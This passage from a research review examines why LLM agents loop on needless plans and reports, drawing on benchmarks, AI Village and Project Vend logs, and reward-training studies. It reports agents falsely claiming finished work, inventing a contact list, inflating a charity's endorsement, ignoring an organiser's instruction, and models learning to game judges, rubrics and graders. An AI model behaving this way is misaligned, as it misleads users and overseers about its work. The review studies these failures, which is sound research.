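where *c* is a constant, often 0.5, and *W* is 1 if the student's answer differs from the teacher's and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the student's average repetition score is 0.2 above the teacher's. With *c* at 0.5, the margin is 0.05 if the answer is right and 0.30 if it is wrong. Training also continues to reward imitation of the teacher, which keeps the student from unlearning good runs.

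Compared with imitation alone, the method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points on the kinds of problem used in training and 4.9 points on related sets. On factual questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, almost level with the teacher's 71.0%, and its lexical score fell from 0.54 to 0.40. Across the eight students, runs used 21% fewer tokens. The share of searches that turned up a needed fact for the first time rose from 38% to 44% for Qwen3-4B and from 28% to 47% for the smallest Gemma model. This share measures progress in verified knowledge, which an agent can't improve just by varying its wording.

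It's less clear that the penalty on repetition caused the gain in accuracy. The paper includes versions of the method in which only one part of the margin is active. These are average accuracies over the mathematics and factual questions:

| Student | Imitation only | Margin from wrong answers | Margin from repetition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
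| Gemma 3 4B | 56.4% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.0% |

Penalizing wrong answers without considering repetition gives most of the improvement. Adding the repetition score adds another 1.0 to 1.6 points, but the paper has no error bars for these results. Repetition may be as much a symptom of the model being lost as a cause of failure. A simpler remedy, making the model less likely to reuse words, supports this reading because it didn't help Qwen3-4B on the factual questions. The strongest setting lowered its accuracy from 66.6% to 61.6%.

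When Cao and colleagues trained agents on the agents' own successful runs, repetition rose in all four cases they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the repetition score went from 0.64 to 0.77. A run can reach the right answer after a lot of pointless repetition, and training on that run teaches the agent to repeat itself as well as to solve the problem.

These results bear on planning only indirectly. The score covers the agent's thoughts, so an agent that wrote the same plan at every turn would score high. But the paper's examples are of repeated searches, and runs were limited to ten turns. The authors list failure to update the plan as one possible cause, alongside misreading a result, trusting a broken tool and not knowing enough to try something else, but the scores don't distinguish between these causes. The results are good evidence that small distilled models get stuck, but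 they can't show how often planning is the reason or whether a large model would do the same.

Researchers also find repetition in systems where several agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read 150 logs and identified 14 types of failure, which their annotators applied consistently (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then used a model to help label more than 1,600 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks running models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In the April 2025 version of the paper, which covered just over 200 logs, repeated steps made up about 17% of the failures and not recognizing when to stop made up another 10%. The researchers deliberately excluded inefficiency, so their results don't count an agent that writes five unnecessary plans and then succeeds.

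The share of repeated steps also depends on how a system connects its agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* mostly covers agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent has a private context, and reports that step repetition doesn't arise there as a separate type of failure.

A bigger difficulty is that successful agents repeat steps too. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same list of failures to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in IT systems. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the list to similar investigations, reports repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Repetition makes sense in this work, because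 an engineer who has restarted a service will check the same reading more than once to see whether it has recovered. Counting repeated steps would therefore greatly overstate the number of stuck agents, unless the count excluded repeats that brought new information.

### Correct reasoning, wrong action

Models can also work out the right step and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using very simple games. In one, the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of coloured buttons with different average payouts. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one before settling on it. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

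The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the greedy option, the button that had given the best rewards so far. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average and stopped trying new ones after about ten presses. Training with rewards from the game narrowed the gap between the models' reasoning and their actions.

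This differs from a planning loop because the models acted at every step. Writing out their reasoning also helped them, since without it they tried only about 25% of the buttons. But the study is another reason not to judge an agent by the quality of its plan.

The smallest model also tended to repeat actions, which may matter more for loops. When one action appeared many times in its history, the model nearly always chose it again, even if the reward was low. It did so 96% of the time with the most repetitive histories, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from learning to imitate text. An agent whose history is full of plans could in principle keep planning for the same reason, because another plan would be the most natural continuation. Their study didn't test this, though, and the tendency was mostly absent in the largest model.

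A mismatch between reasoning and action also occurs in realistic work. It made up about 14% of the failures in the April 2025 version of the multi-agent study. In the IT runs, Sebin and colleagues found it in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's logs and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. A typical case was a correct plan followed by an unrelated or redundant tool call. Kimi-K2 showed the mismatch in 92% of its failed runs, and the article says the model overthinks, with long reasoning but poor execution. About a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs also went off course. Often a tool returned a minor error, and the agent stopped working on the outage and began debugging its own scripts.

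Gemini was by far the most successful of the three models, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve, but three models are too few to establish a trend. It's also unclear how much harm the mismatch does. The article lists it once among the failures that strongly distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and elsewhere among those an agent can recover from.

### Tests of newer models

Tests published in 2026 cover much stronger models and mostly find that they hesitate too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 frontier models in four harnesses on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled both versions correctly in only about 59% of pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at holding back.

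Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, acting correctly in 91.7% of the tasks that called for action but holding back in only 43.6% of those that didn't. An agent stuck in a planning loop would fail a task that calls for action, so at most 8.3% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs on those tasks got stuck, and probably far fewer, because other mistakes also count as failures. That limit applies to one model on one benchmark, and longer tasks would give an agent more opportunity to get stuck.

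*ComplexMCP* (2026) also describes agents that act too soon. Its tasks use a simulated set of connected software tools whose state can change. The most common failure was to proceed as if nothing had happened there before, and the paper calls the agents "proactive executors" rather than "perceptive planners". GPT-5, by contrast, often gave up politely after a temporary tool error that a retry might have fixed. This resembles the premature disengagement that Cuadron and colleagues described, so at least one of their three patterns has persisted in a much newer model.

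*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) comes closer to showing wasted planning. It compared ways of prompting and organizing agents on short planning problems, with solutions of 2 to 30 actions. The most expensive methods cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success. The instructions warned that some problems might be impossible, but the four models rarely recognized those problems and wasted effort trying to solve them. Yet when the models could inspect the current state before acting, they tended not to. The same agents could therefore plan too much and check the current state too little. The extra planning in this study was mostly the designers' choice, because they set the strategy that each agent followed.

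Other recent work measures planning without testing for loops. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) evaluates the plans of 12 models on 4,209 cases, including whether the models notice that a task can't be done. A model could score well on it and still never carry out a plan. *TRACE* sorts failures into problems with actions and plans, with monitoring, and with judging the outcome. These categories are also much broader than a planning loop.

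None of these tests isolates planning or summarizing loops. One reason is that benchmarks usually report final success and not the planning that led to it, as Oota and colleagues point out. A direct test would have to search the logs for plans and reports that made no difference to the run. Until someone does that with current models, anyone who needs a rate for their own agents will have to measure it from their logs.

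## What long-running agents did in practice

Benchmark tasks usually have a clear end, but the AI Village gives agents goals such as "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" and leaves them to work for days or weeks. It therefore shows what agents do when nobody has defined what counts as finished, which in 2025 was often paperwork.

AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, has run the AI Village every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and all of them share a group chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the harness, which shows the agent its current goal, memory file and recent events. The agent then takes one action, such as a click or a chat message. Every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember before a new session starts. When the memory file gets too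 long, the agent has to shorten it. The organisers rarely step in, typically posting the goal and then one to four more messages during the week.

### An instruction to stop making documents

On October 6, 2025, the organisers let the seven agents choose their own goals for the week, on two conditions. The agents had been producing too much paperwork, so the kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), specified something "that doesn't involve creating documents or spreadsheets". The organisers also told the agents to stop tracking and reporting supposed software bugs, which were really the agents' own mistakes in using their computers.

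Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven agents, wrote the account of what they did next, and AI Digest warns that the account may contain inaccuracies. Sonnet 4.5 calls itself the star of the first day and says it made six pieces of computer-generated art. According to the account, o3 tried to build a program that fetches NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and struggled with login and formatting errors all week. Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled a news digest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built an interactive chart, and GPT-5 archived research papers and verified each file. Claude Opus 4.1 spent two days comparing online learning platforms. On the third day, an organiser told the agents to focus on their goals and stop waiting around. Opus then wrote an "AI Ethics and Governance Framework 2025", followed by a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days.

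Opus ignored the instruction, but most of the other agents found something else to do. Even o3, which accomplished little during its week, kept running its program and trying to fix the errors rather than getting stuck in a planning loop.

The goals of the previous months explain the ban. In July the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark and test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's timeline, which a model also summarized, the agents wrote benchmark documents for two weeks until someone told them to start testing, and Claude Opus 4 then raced through more than 50 tests. But Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a signed report from the organisers, that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 tests and had done only a fraction of them. The summarizing model seems to have repeated the agent's claim as fact.

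The agents' search for an event venue shows that they could spend weeks preparing while taking few actions. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that over 26 days, o3 emailed one venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed three, and Opus 4, which joined partway through, emailed four. The agents ran for two hours each weekday, so they sent those eight emails in roughly 35 hours of running time. An organiser eventually told them to stop spending time on venues and pick a public park, and according to AI Digest they then settled on a park and a date. Twenty-three people came. The agents did need a venue, but finding one depended on replies from people they had hardly contacted.

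Tekofsky reports that o3 and GPT-5 were notorious for neglecting their goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end". o3 also invented a contact list of 93 people for the event. The other agents believed it was real, and the group spent more than eight hours searching for it. After months of such incidents, the organisers removed o3 from the Village.

### A finished fundraiser and 80 error reports

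The Village's first goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents raised $1,984. Afterward, four of them (GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote a six-section report on the campaign, with an executive summary, lessons learned and recommendations. The model-written account in AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal* praises their efficiency.

It's debatable whether the report was a waste. It couldn't raise any more money, and no new donations were coming in. But the agents had no other assigned work, and lessons from one campaign could have helped with the next. They then planned a project called One-Million-Reach, with folders, a task sheet and a kickoff agenda. Within a week the organisers had set them a different goal.

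A much clearer summarizing loop occurred during the same two days. A link to a shared spreadsheet didn't work, and three of the agents reported the same error about 30 times, phrasing it slightly differently each time. When the folder for the new project failed in the same way for Gemini, more than 50 further messages followed. These counts are rough, but nearly all of the messages could have been left out without changing anything.

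According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents also tended to write coordination documents during the fundraiser instead of raising money. The organisers' *Season Recap of the Village* concludes more broadly that all the agents were poor at prioritizing. Poor prioritization fits the venue search better than an explanation based on planning alone, because the agents could send an email but often chose something less useful.

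### What changed with newer models

The organisers saw large improvements by the end of 2025. Tekofsky reports that, unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not hallucinated resources or abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing 15 chess matches and making 18 digital museum exhibits, compared with Sonnet's 8 of each. These counts don't measure the quality of the exhibits. The newer agents also stayed on task longer, but often became less effective after they had done the most obvious work.

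Tekofsky describes the events as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often. One reason is that the Village has only one instance of each model, so a habit could come from the model or from something in that instance's memory. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its misclicks as system bugs and then expected more bugs. The agents also influence each other through the chat. They mostly work by looking at a screen and clicking, which was a particular weakness of early 2025 models, so some of what looked like avoidance may have been inability to use the software. GPT-5.2 had also been in the Village for less than three months when the report came out, so it had less time to develop bad habits.

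The harness is a less likely explanation for the agents' performance. To check, the organisers ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Binksmith writes that they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies over four months.

In 2026 the agents found new kinds of busywork. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on, and compares this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new tasks. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a blogging site for agents, which had 37 writers. Kimi K2.6 arrived in the last days of that year's fundraiser, posted heavily on message boards for agents and then just waited.

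That fundraiser brought in 510 dollars, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience rather than to the busywork. In 2025, most donors were people who watched the agents and could advise them in the chat. By 2026, only agents could use the chat, and they promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs. The 2026 agents also produced websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they were less good at choosing work that would lead to donations.

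For weeks, the agents also overestimated how well they were doing. According to a model's summary of AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, they had been celebrating beating the previous year's total because they thought it was $232. An organiser had to tell them it was $1,984.

Summaries also still pile up. In June 2026 the Village held a three-hour event in San Francisco with 15 human guests. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, agents in a second chat room made 253 web pages documenting the event as it happened, or about 1.4 pages a minute. That room is for older and smaller models, so this doesn't show what the strongest models of the time would have done.

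### Records that no agent reopens

Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, argues in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, that agents rarely use these documents later. Many might be worth writing if they did. The agents wrote onboarding guides but didn't point newcomers to them, and they wrote down lessons they later had to relearn. A tool for searching the Village's history didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4's repeated searches suggest one reason, which is that an agent can look something up without acting on it.

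To explain when records do help, Kozobarich cites *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers built a simulated world on a grid, where agents have limited lifespans and must gather energy to survive. The agents can talk, reproduce and create texts called artifacts. An artifact stays in the world after its author dies, so a later agent can read it, change it or build on it. A separate model analyses the logs without intervening.

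According to Kozobarich, information became more stable across agents and over time when agents read, modified and combined artifacts. Artifacts that later agents ignored did little for the group. When the researchers encouraged agents to be more creative in one version of the experiment, the agents produced more artifacts in the short term but spent less effort moving around and gathering resources, and their society became less stable. So writing had a downside even when nothing was wrong with the texts. A survival game is very different from office work, but it plausibly suggests that someone who asks an agent to keep notes should also check that a later session opens them.

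Reusing a record can also do harm when the record is wrong. During the poverty goal, the agents built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated it as evidence that their tool was useful and saved that claim in memory for future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The note meets the test of being used in a later step, but the task would have gone better without it.

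Kozobarich thinks much of the extra work comes from agents failing to detect when they are done. The organisers once asked for ideas for a tool that would let agents ask humans to do physical tasks. Within five minutes, a proposal for a scavenger hunt had grown to include time capsules, sensor data and events across 24 time zones, and o3 had started on a flowchart for it. Each addition made some sense given the one before. Similarly, when the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations, it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy.

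The same uncertainty can make agents stop early. After a run of sessions with technical trouble, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. The organisers eventually added an automatic reminder for idle agents, and Sonnet resumed work after several reminders.

Restrictions on outreach also contributed to some of the paperwork. In a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. The organisers had restricted contact with strangers after agents sent unsolicited emails full of false claims, and an agent now needs approval before writing to anyone who hasn't contacted it first. Kozobarich thinks the agents could still have done more outreach within these rules.

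### A shop whose managers chatted all night

Project Vend is a useful comparison because a shop has an obvious measure of progress. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools. It also had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and required reports.

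Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange they congratulated each other on their ultimate final achievement after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius listed "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey" among its completion metrics. Both agents were sending status reports, and each report prompted a more enthusiastic reply.

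The nightly conversations may have displaced few sales, since the shop was in an office. Weeks with a loss became rare over the second phase. Anthropic doubts that the manager, Cash, deserves the credit, because Cash approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. More forceful instructions eventually stopped the nightly conversations.

One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before giving a customer a quote. Unlike the chats, these checks changed what Claudius did next. It quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times.

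### What developers complain about

A much larger set of logs helps show how often such problems bother ordinary users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Where the log named the agent, it was mostly Cursor or Claude Code. The developers had made the sessions public, and they date from September 2024 to April 2026. Most of the logs don't record which model the agent used.

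The researchers had GPT-5.4 look for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer visibly objected. After a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, 16,118 episodes remained. In a sample of 200, human reviewers judged 93% to be genuine.

In 22.6% of the episodes in which developers complained, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming that something was finished or working when it wasn't. For instance, when a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was complete, it replied that all ten of the feature's tasks were in place. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error about a missing database column. These roughly 3,600 episodes came from at most 18% of sessions, since some sessions may have had more than one. The true rate of false reports could be higher, because the method misses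 any that the developer didn't notice or corrected without comment.

Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints from February 2025 to April 2026. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so false reports may not have become more common. When the researchers analysed code editors and command-line agents separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either group. Some of the overall rise could have come from command-line agents, which had more complaints of this kind and became more common in the later months.

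The study can't show how often agents announced work and then didn't do it, which would be closer to a planning loop. The second pass dropped claims that an agent "only said it would but did not do it". Many coding tools record edits and commands outside the chat, so an edit missing from the transcript may still have been made. These claims made up 36% of what the second pass removed, or about 4,900 episodes. That is more than the number of confirmed false reports, but nobody can tell from these logs how many were real.

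In *Agents yield plans instead of answers*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer describes agents that reply "I will now…" and then do nothing. This usually happened when a tool had failed or the agent expected a tool that didn't exist, but sometimes it happened without either cause. A forum thread can't show how common this is.

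## Tracing the cause to ratings that favour long, readable text

An agent that writes "I will now fix the bug" and then stops has produced a sentence that people might rate well if they didn't check on the bug. One explanation for planning and summarizing loops is that training rewarded the model for text like this. It has four premises:

1. People and model judges can see an agent's text more easily than its results.
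2. They give higher scores to long, orderly text.
3. Training makes the model produce more of whatever scores well.
4. The habit carries over to agent work, where it turns into needless plans and reports.

Direct evidence shows that judges miss bad results and that training amplifies whatever judges reward. The evidence that judges still favour long text is mixed, and hardly anyone has tested whether the habit carries over to agents.

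### How a comparison becomes a reward

In preference training, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The usual formula, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, also use, is

*P*(A beats B) = sigmoid(*r*_A − *r*_B),

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the better one about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to write answers that get high scores.

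Suppose the reward model has learned to score an answer by its quality plus 0.002 per token.

| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Length bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 | 200 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Padded | 0.6 | 600 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The padded answer leads by 0.4, so it wins about 60% of the time. Without the length bonus, it would win about 40%.

Reinforcement learning can turn a weak preference among raters, such as 60%, into a strong habit in the model, because it pushes the model towards the answer with the higher reward instead of reproducing the 60–40 split. Training usually includes a penalty of strength *λ* for drifting away from the original model. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of writing the padded answer by *e*^(0.4/*λ*). If *λ* is 0.1, that is about 55, so a model that started out writing the two answers equally often would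 write the padded one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the habit can still become strong.

### Length in preference training

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward came from length. They trained Llama-7B on human ratings of answers to general questions (a dataset called WebGPT), upvotes from a technical forum, and machine-made preferences between dialogues. Answers became longer in all three settings, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the forum, where answers were already close to the length limit.

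They also tried a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for standard training. The judges were models that may favour length. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of comparisons, so length alone wasn't enough to raise the win rate.

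When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT ratings by length, the reward model stopped favouring long answers, but its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. It had apparently learned little about quality apart from length.

That was a small model in 2023, and evaluators have since learned to correct for length. In the AlpacaEval test, a model judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices and removes that effect from the win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. So people on that site seem to reward length less than the uncorrected judge did. But the correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*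 (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length it was told to write. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for models to raise their scores without doing better work.

### When raters can't easily check the result

Text that persuades people of something false is harder to correct for than length, which is easy to measure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write short programs. They then paid people to judge whether the output was correct. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer, while students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

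| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. The imperfect reward therefore caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

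The results for programs don't fit the idea that training favours readable text. The model trained to answer questions wrote more coherent arguments and more convincing fake evidence, but the model trained to write programs produced incorrect code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. The students relied heavily on a few simple tests, and the training reward imitated those tests, so nothing rewarded clear code. Training should favour readable text only where raters judge mainly by reading.

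People who use coding agents may well give higher ratings to long, readable text. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users preferred an agent to a chatbot and found it more helpful, even though they recognized that they understood the resulting code less well. People who understand the code less have to rely more on the agent's own report.

### Rewards from checklists

Developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request, to score work that no program can check. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. This should be harder to exploit than a score based on overall impression, because each point has a stated reason.

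In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. Among the criteria the judge newly credited on medical questions, the share that three frontier models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

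Even with the stronger judge, the medical answers got worse in other ways. The three frontier models picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and few criteria penalized padding or mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by changing the balance.

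*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline in medical advice from Qwen3-4B, but finds that length wasn't responsible. After training, the model wrote four times as much. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria that weren't part of the training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't help. Grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

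When a reward simply adds up points, a model can miss the most important decision and make up for it with easy extras. The researchers showed this by editing answers from the untrained model. Adding the name of a concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording alone changed it.

A rubric for agents could easily have the same weakness. If "states a clear plan", "documents progress" and "fixes the bug" earn one point each, an agent can get two of the three points without fixing anything. The rubric's designer can check for this before training by taking a good run, removing the fix, adding a plan and comparing the scores.

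Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest evidence that models find and exploit such weaknesses. They deliberately biased a judge by adding a bonus for certain words, a blessing, a particular format or self-praise. In six of eight runs, Qwen3-4B learned to collect the bonus and ended up worse at the task than a model trained without one. It generally found the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Clear reports often accompany good work, so a model would probably find a bonus for them quickly.

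### Judges of agents' reports and runs

Research agents produce long reports, so a bias towards length would matter a lot when rating their work. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two judge models score 980 financial reports by ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3. Doubling a report's length was associated with about 6 more points out of 100 from one judge and 4 from the other, but the longer reports may have contained more analysis. When the researchers made 30 reports 40% longer by adding irrelevant text or repeating paragraphs, the scores didn't detectably rise. The test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points. It also didn't cover on-topic padding, which an agent with nothing new to say would probably write.

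Two other studies suggest that length has little effect on scores for such reports. *DEER* (2025) found almost no association between length and score across 800 reports. In *Caesar* (2026), the correlation was 0.47 across all agents but −0.13 among agents built for deep research. The deep research agents wrote longer and better reports than the simpler agents, which made length look more important than it was.

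Judges have more trouble telling whether an agent did the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether they could distinguish real successes from runs where the agent wrongly claimed success. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even with a full description of what the agent should have done. The judges also rated runs lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. An agent trained on these judgments would learn to write confident reports. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that judges' verdicts on a web agent can change when the agent describes its work differently, even if its actions stay the same.

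Judges also seem to use detail as a stand-in for correctness. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges compared answers to questions about images. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, they were right more than 65% of the time, but when it was wrong in half of cases, they did barely better than guessing.

### Does the habit carry over to agents?

None of these studies shows that a model trained on ratings of text will write needless plans when it works as an agent. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) ran the closest test, in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. They trained models on written examples of gaming a scoring rule, then ran them as agents in the household simulation ALFWorld. They added actions to the simulation that let an agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished.

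A Qwen model trained only on harmless examples cheated in 0.3% of its steps. When half the examples involved gaming, it cheated in 45%, but when all of them did, it cheated in only 1.9%. A Llama model did not cheat in any reported version. So a habit learned from text can affect an agent's actions, but the effect is hard to predict. Picking a cheat from a list of actions is also very different from rewriting a plan.

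*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that cheating carried over in the other direction. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks while using tools also cheated without tools.

### The case against

The strongest objection is that developers now train coding agents largely on outcomes, such as whether the code passes its tests. An agent that uses its whole budget on planning fails those tests and gets no reward for the plan. *PRIOR* (2026), which studied models that work with images, found that after outcome-only training, a model's tendency to start using tools depended on whether attempts with tools succeeded more often than attempts without them. So if acting works during training, outcome rewards should encourage the agent to act.

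Recent models also seem to write shorter text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default than earlier models. It adds that the model may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear, so a short message can still take the place of action.

But outcome rewards don't necessarily remove needless planning. A run that passes the tests after five useless plans can still earn the full reward, and Cao and colleagues found that small agents repeated themselves more after training on their own successful runs. Developers also still need ratings or rubrics for work that tests can't check. Some also reward intermediate steps, which could include the plans themselves.

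The explanation is therefore weakest for coding agents trained mainly on tests. It is more plausible for agents that write reports or pursue open-ended goals, like those in the AI Village. But even the AI Village agents had no clear definition of when they were done, which could have led them to produce paperwork however they were trained. Ratings also explain needless reports better than needless planning in hidden reasoning, because a rater who never sees the reasoning can't reward it directly.

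### An experiment that would test it

To test whether the habit carries over, researchers could take one model that can use tools and train three copies of it on comparisons of chat answers, with no agent runs in the training data. The copies would differ only in the ratings:

- the original human ratings
- the same ratings, rebalanced so that length and formatting don't predict the winner
- altered ratings that consistently favour long, structured answers

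Each copy would then do the same tasks in the same harness, with checkpoints to measure progress. The researchers would count the plans and reports that no later step used, and rerun some of the tasks with those texts deleted to check that they were useless.

If the copy trained to favour long answers produced the largest amount of useless text as an agent and the rebalanced copy the smallest, the habit would have carried over from chat to agent work. If the copies wrote differently in chat but behaved alike as agents, that would be strong evidence against this explanation for loops. Further training that rewarded each copy for passing tests would show whether outcome rewards remove the habit. The experiment would need several repetitions because the results in Wilhelm and Kao's study were so erratic.

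Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although small open models and existing preference data would be enough for a first version.

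## Tracing the cause to rewards for intermediate steps

Ratings usually apply to a finished answer, but some developers also reward a model for each intermediate step, which can teach it to keep taking steps. In experiments on mathematics problems, small models trained this way filled their solutions with empty steps or discussed a problem without solving it. There is less evidence of this in agents that use tools, and the developers of several leading open models seem to rely mainly on rewards for the final result.

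### Why trainers reward steps

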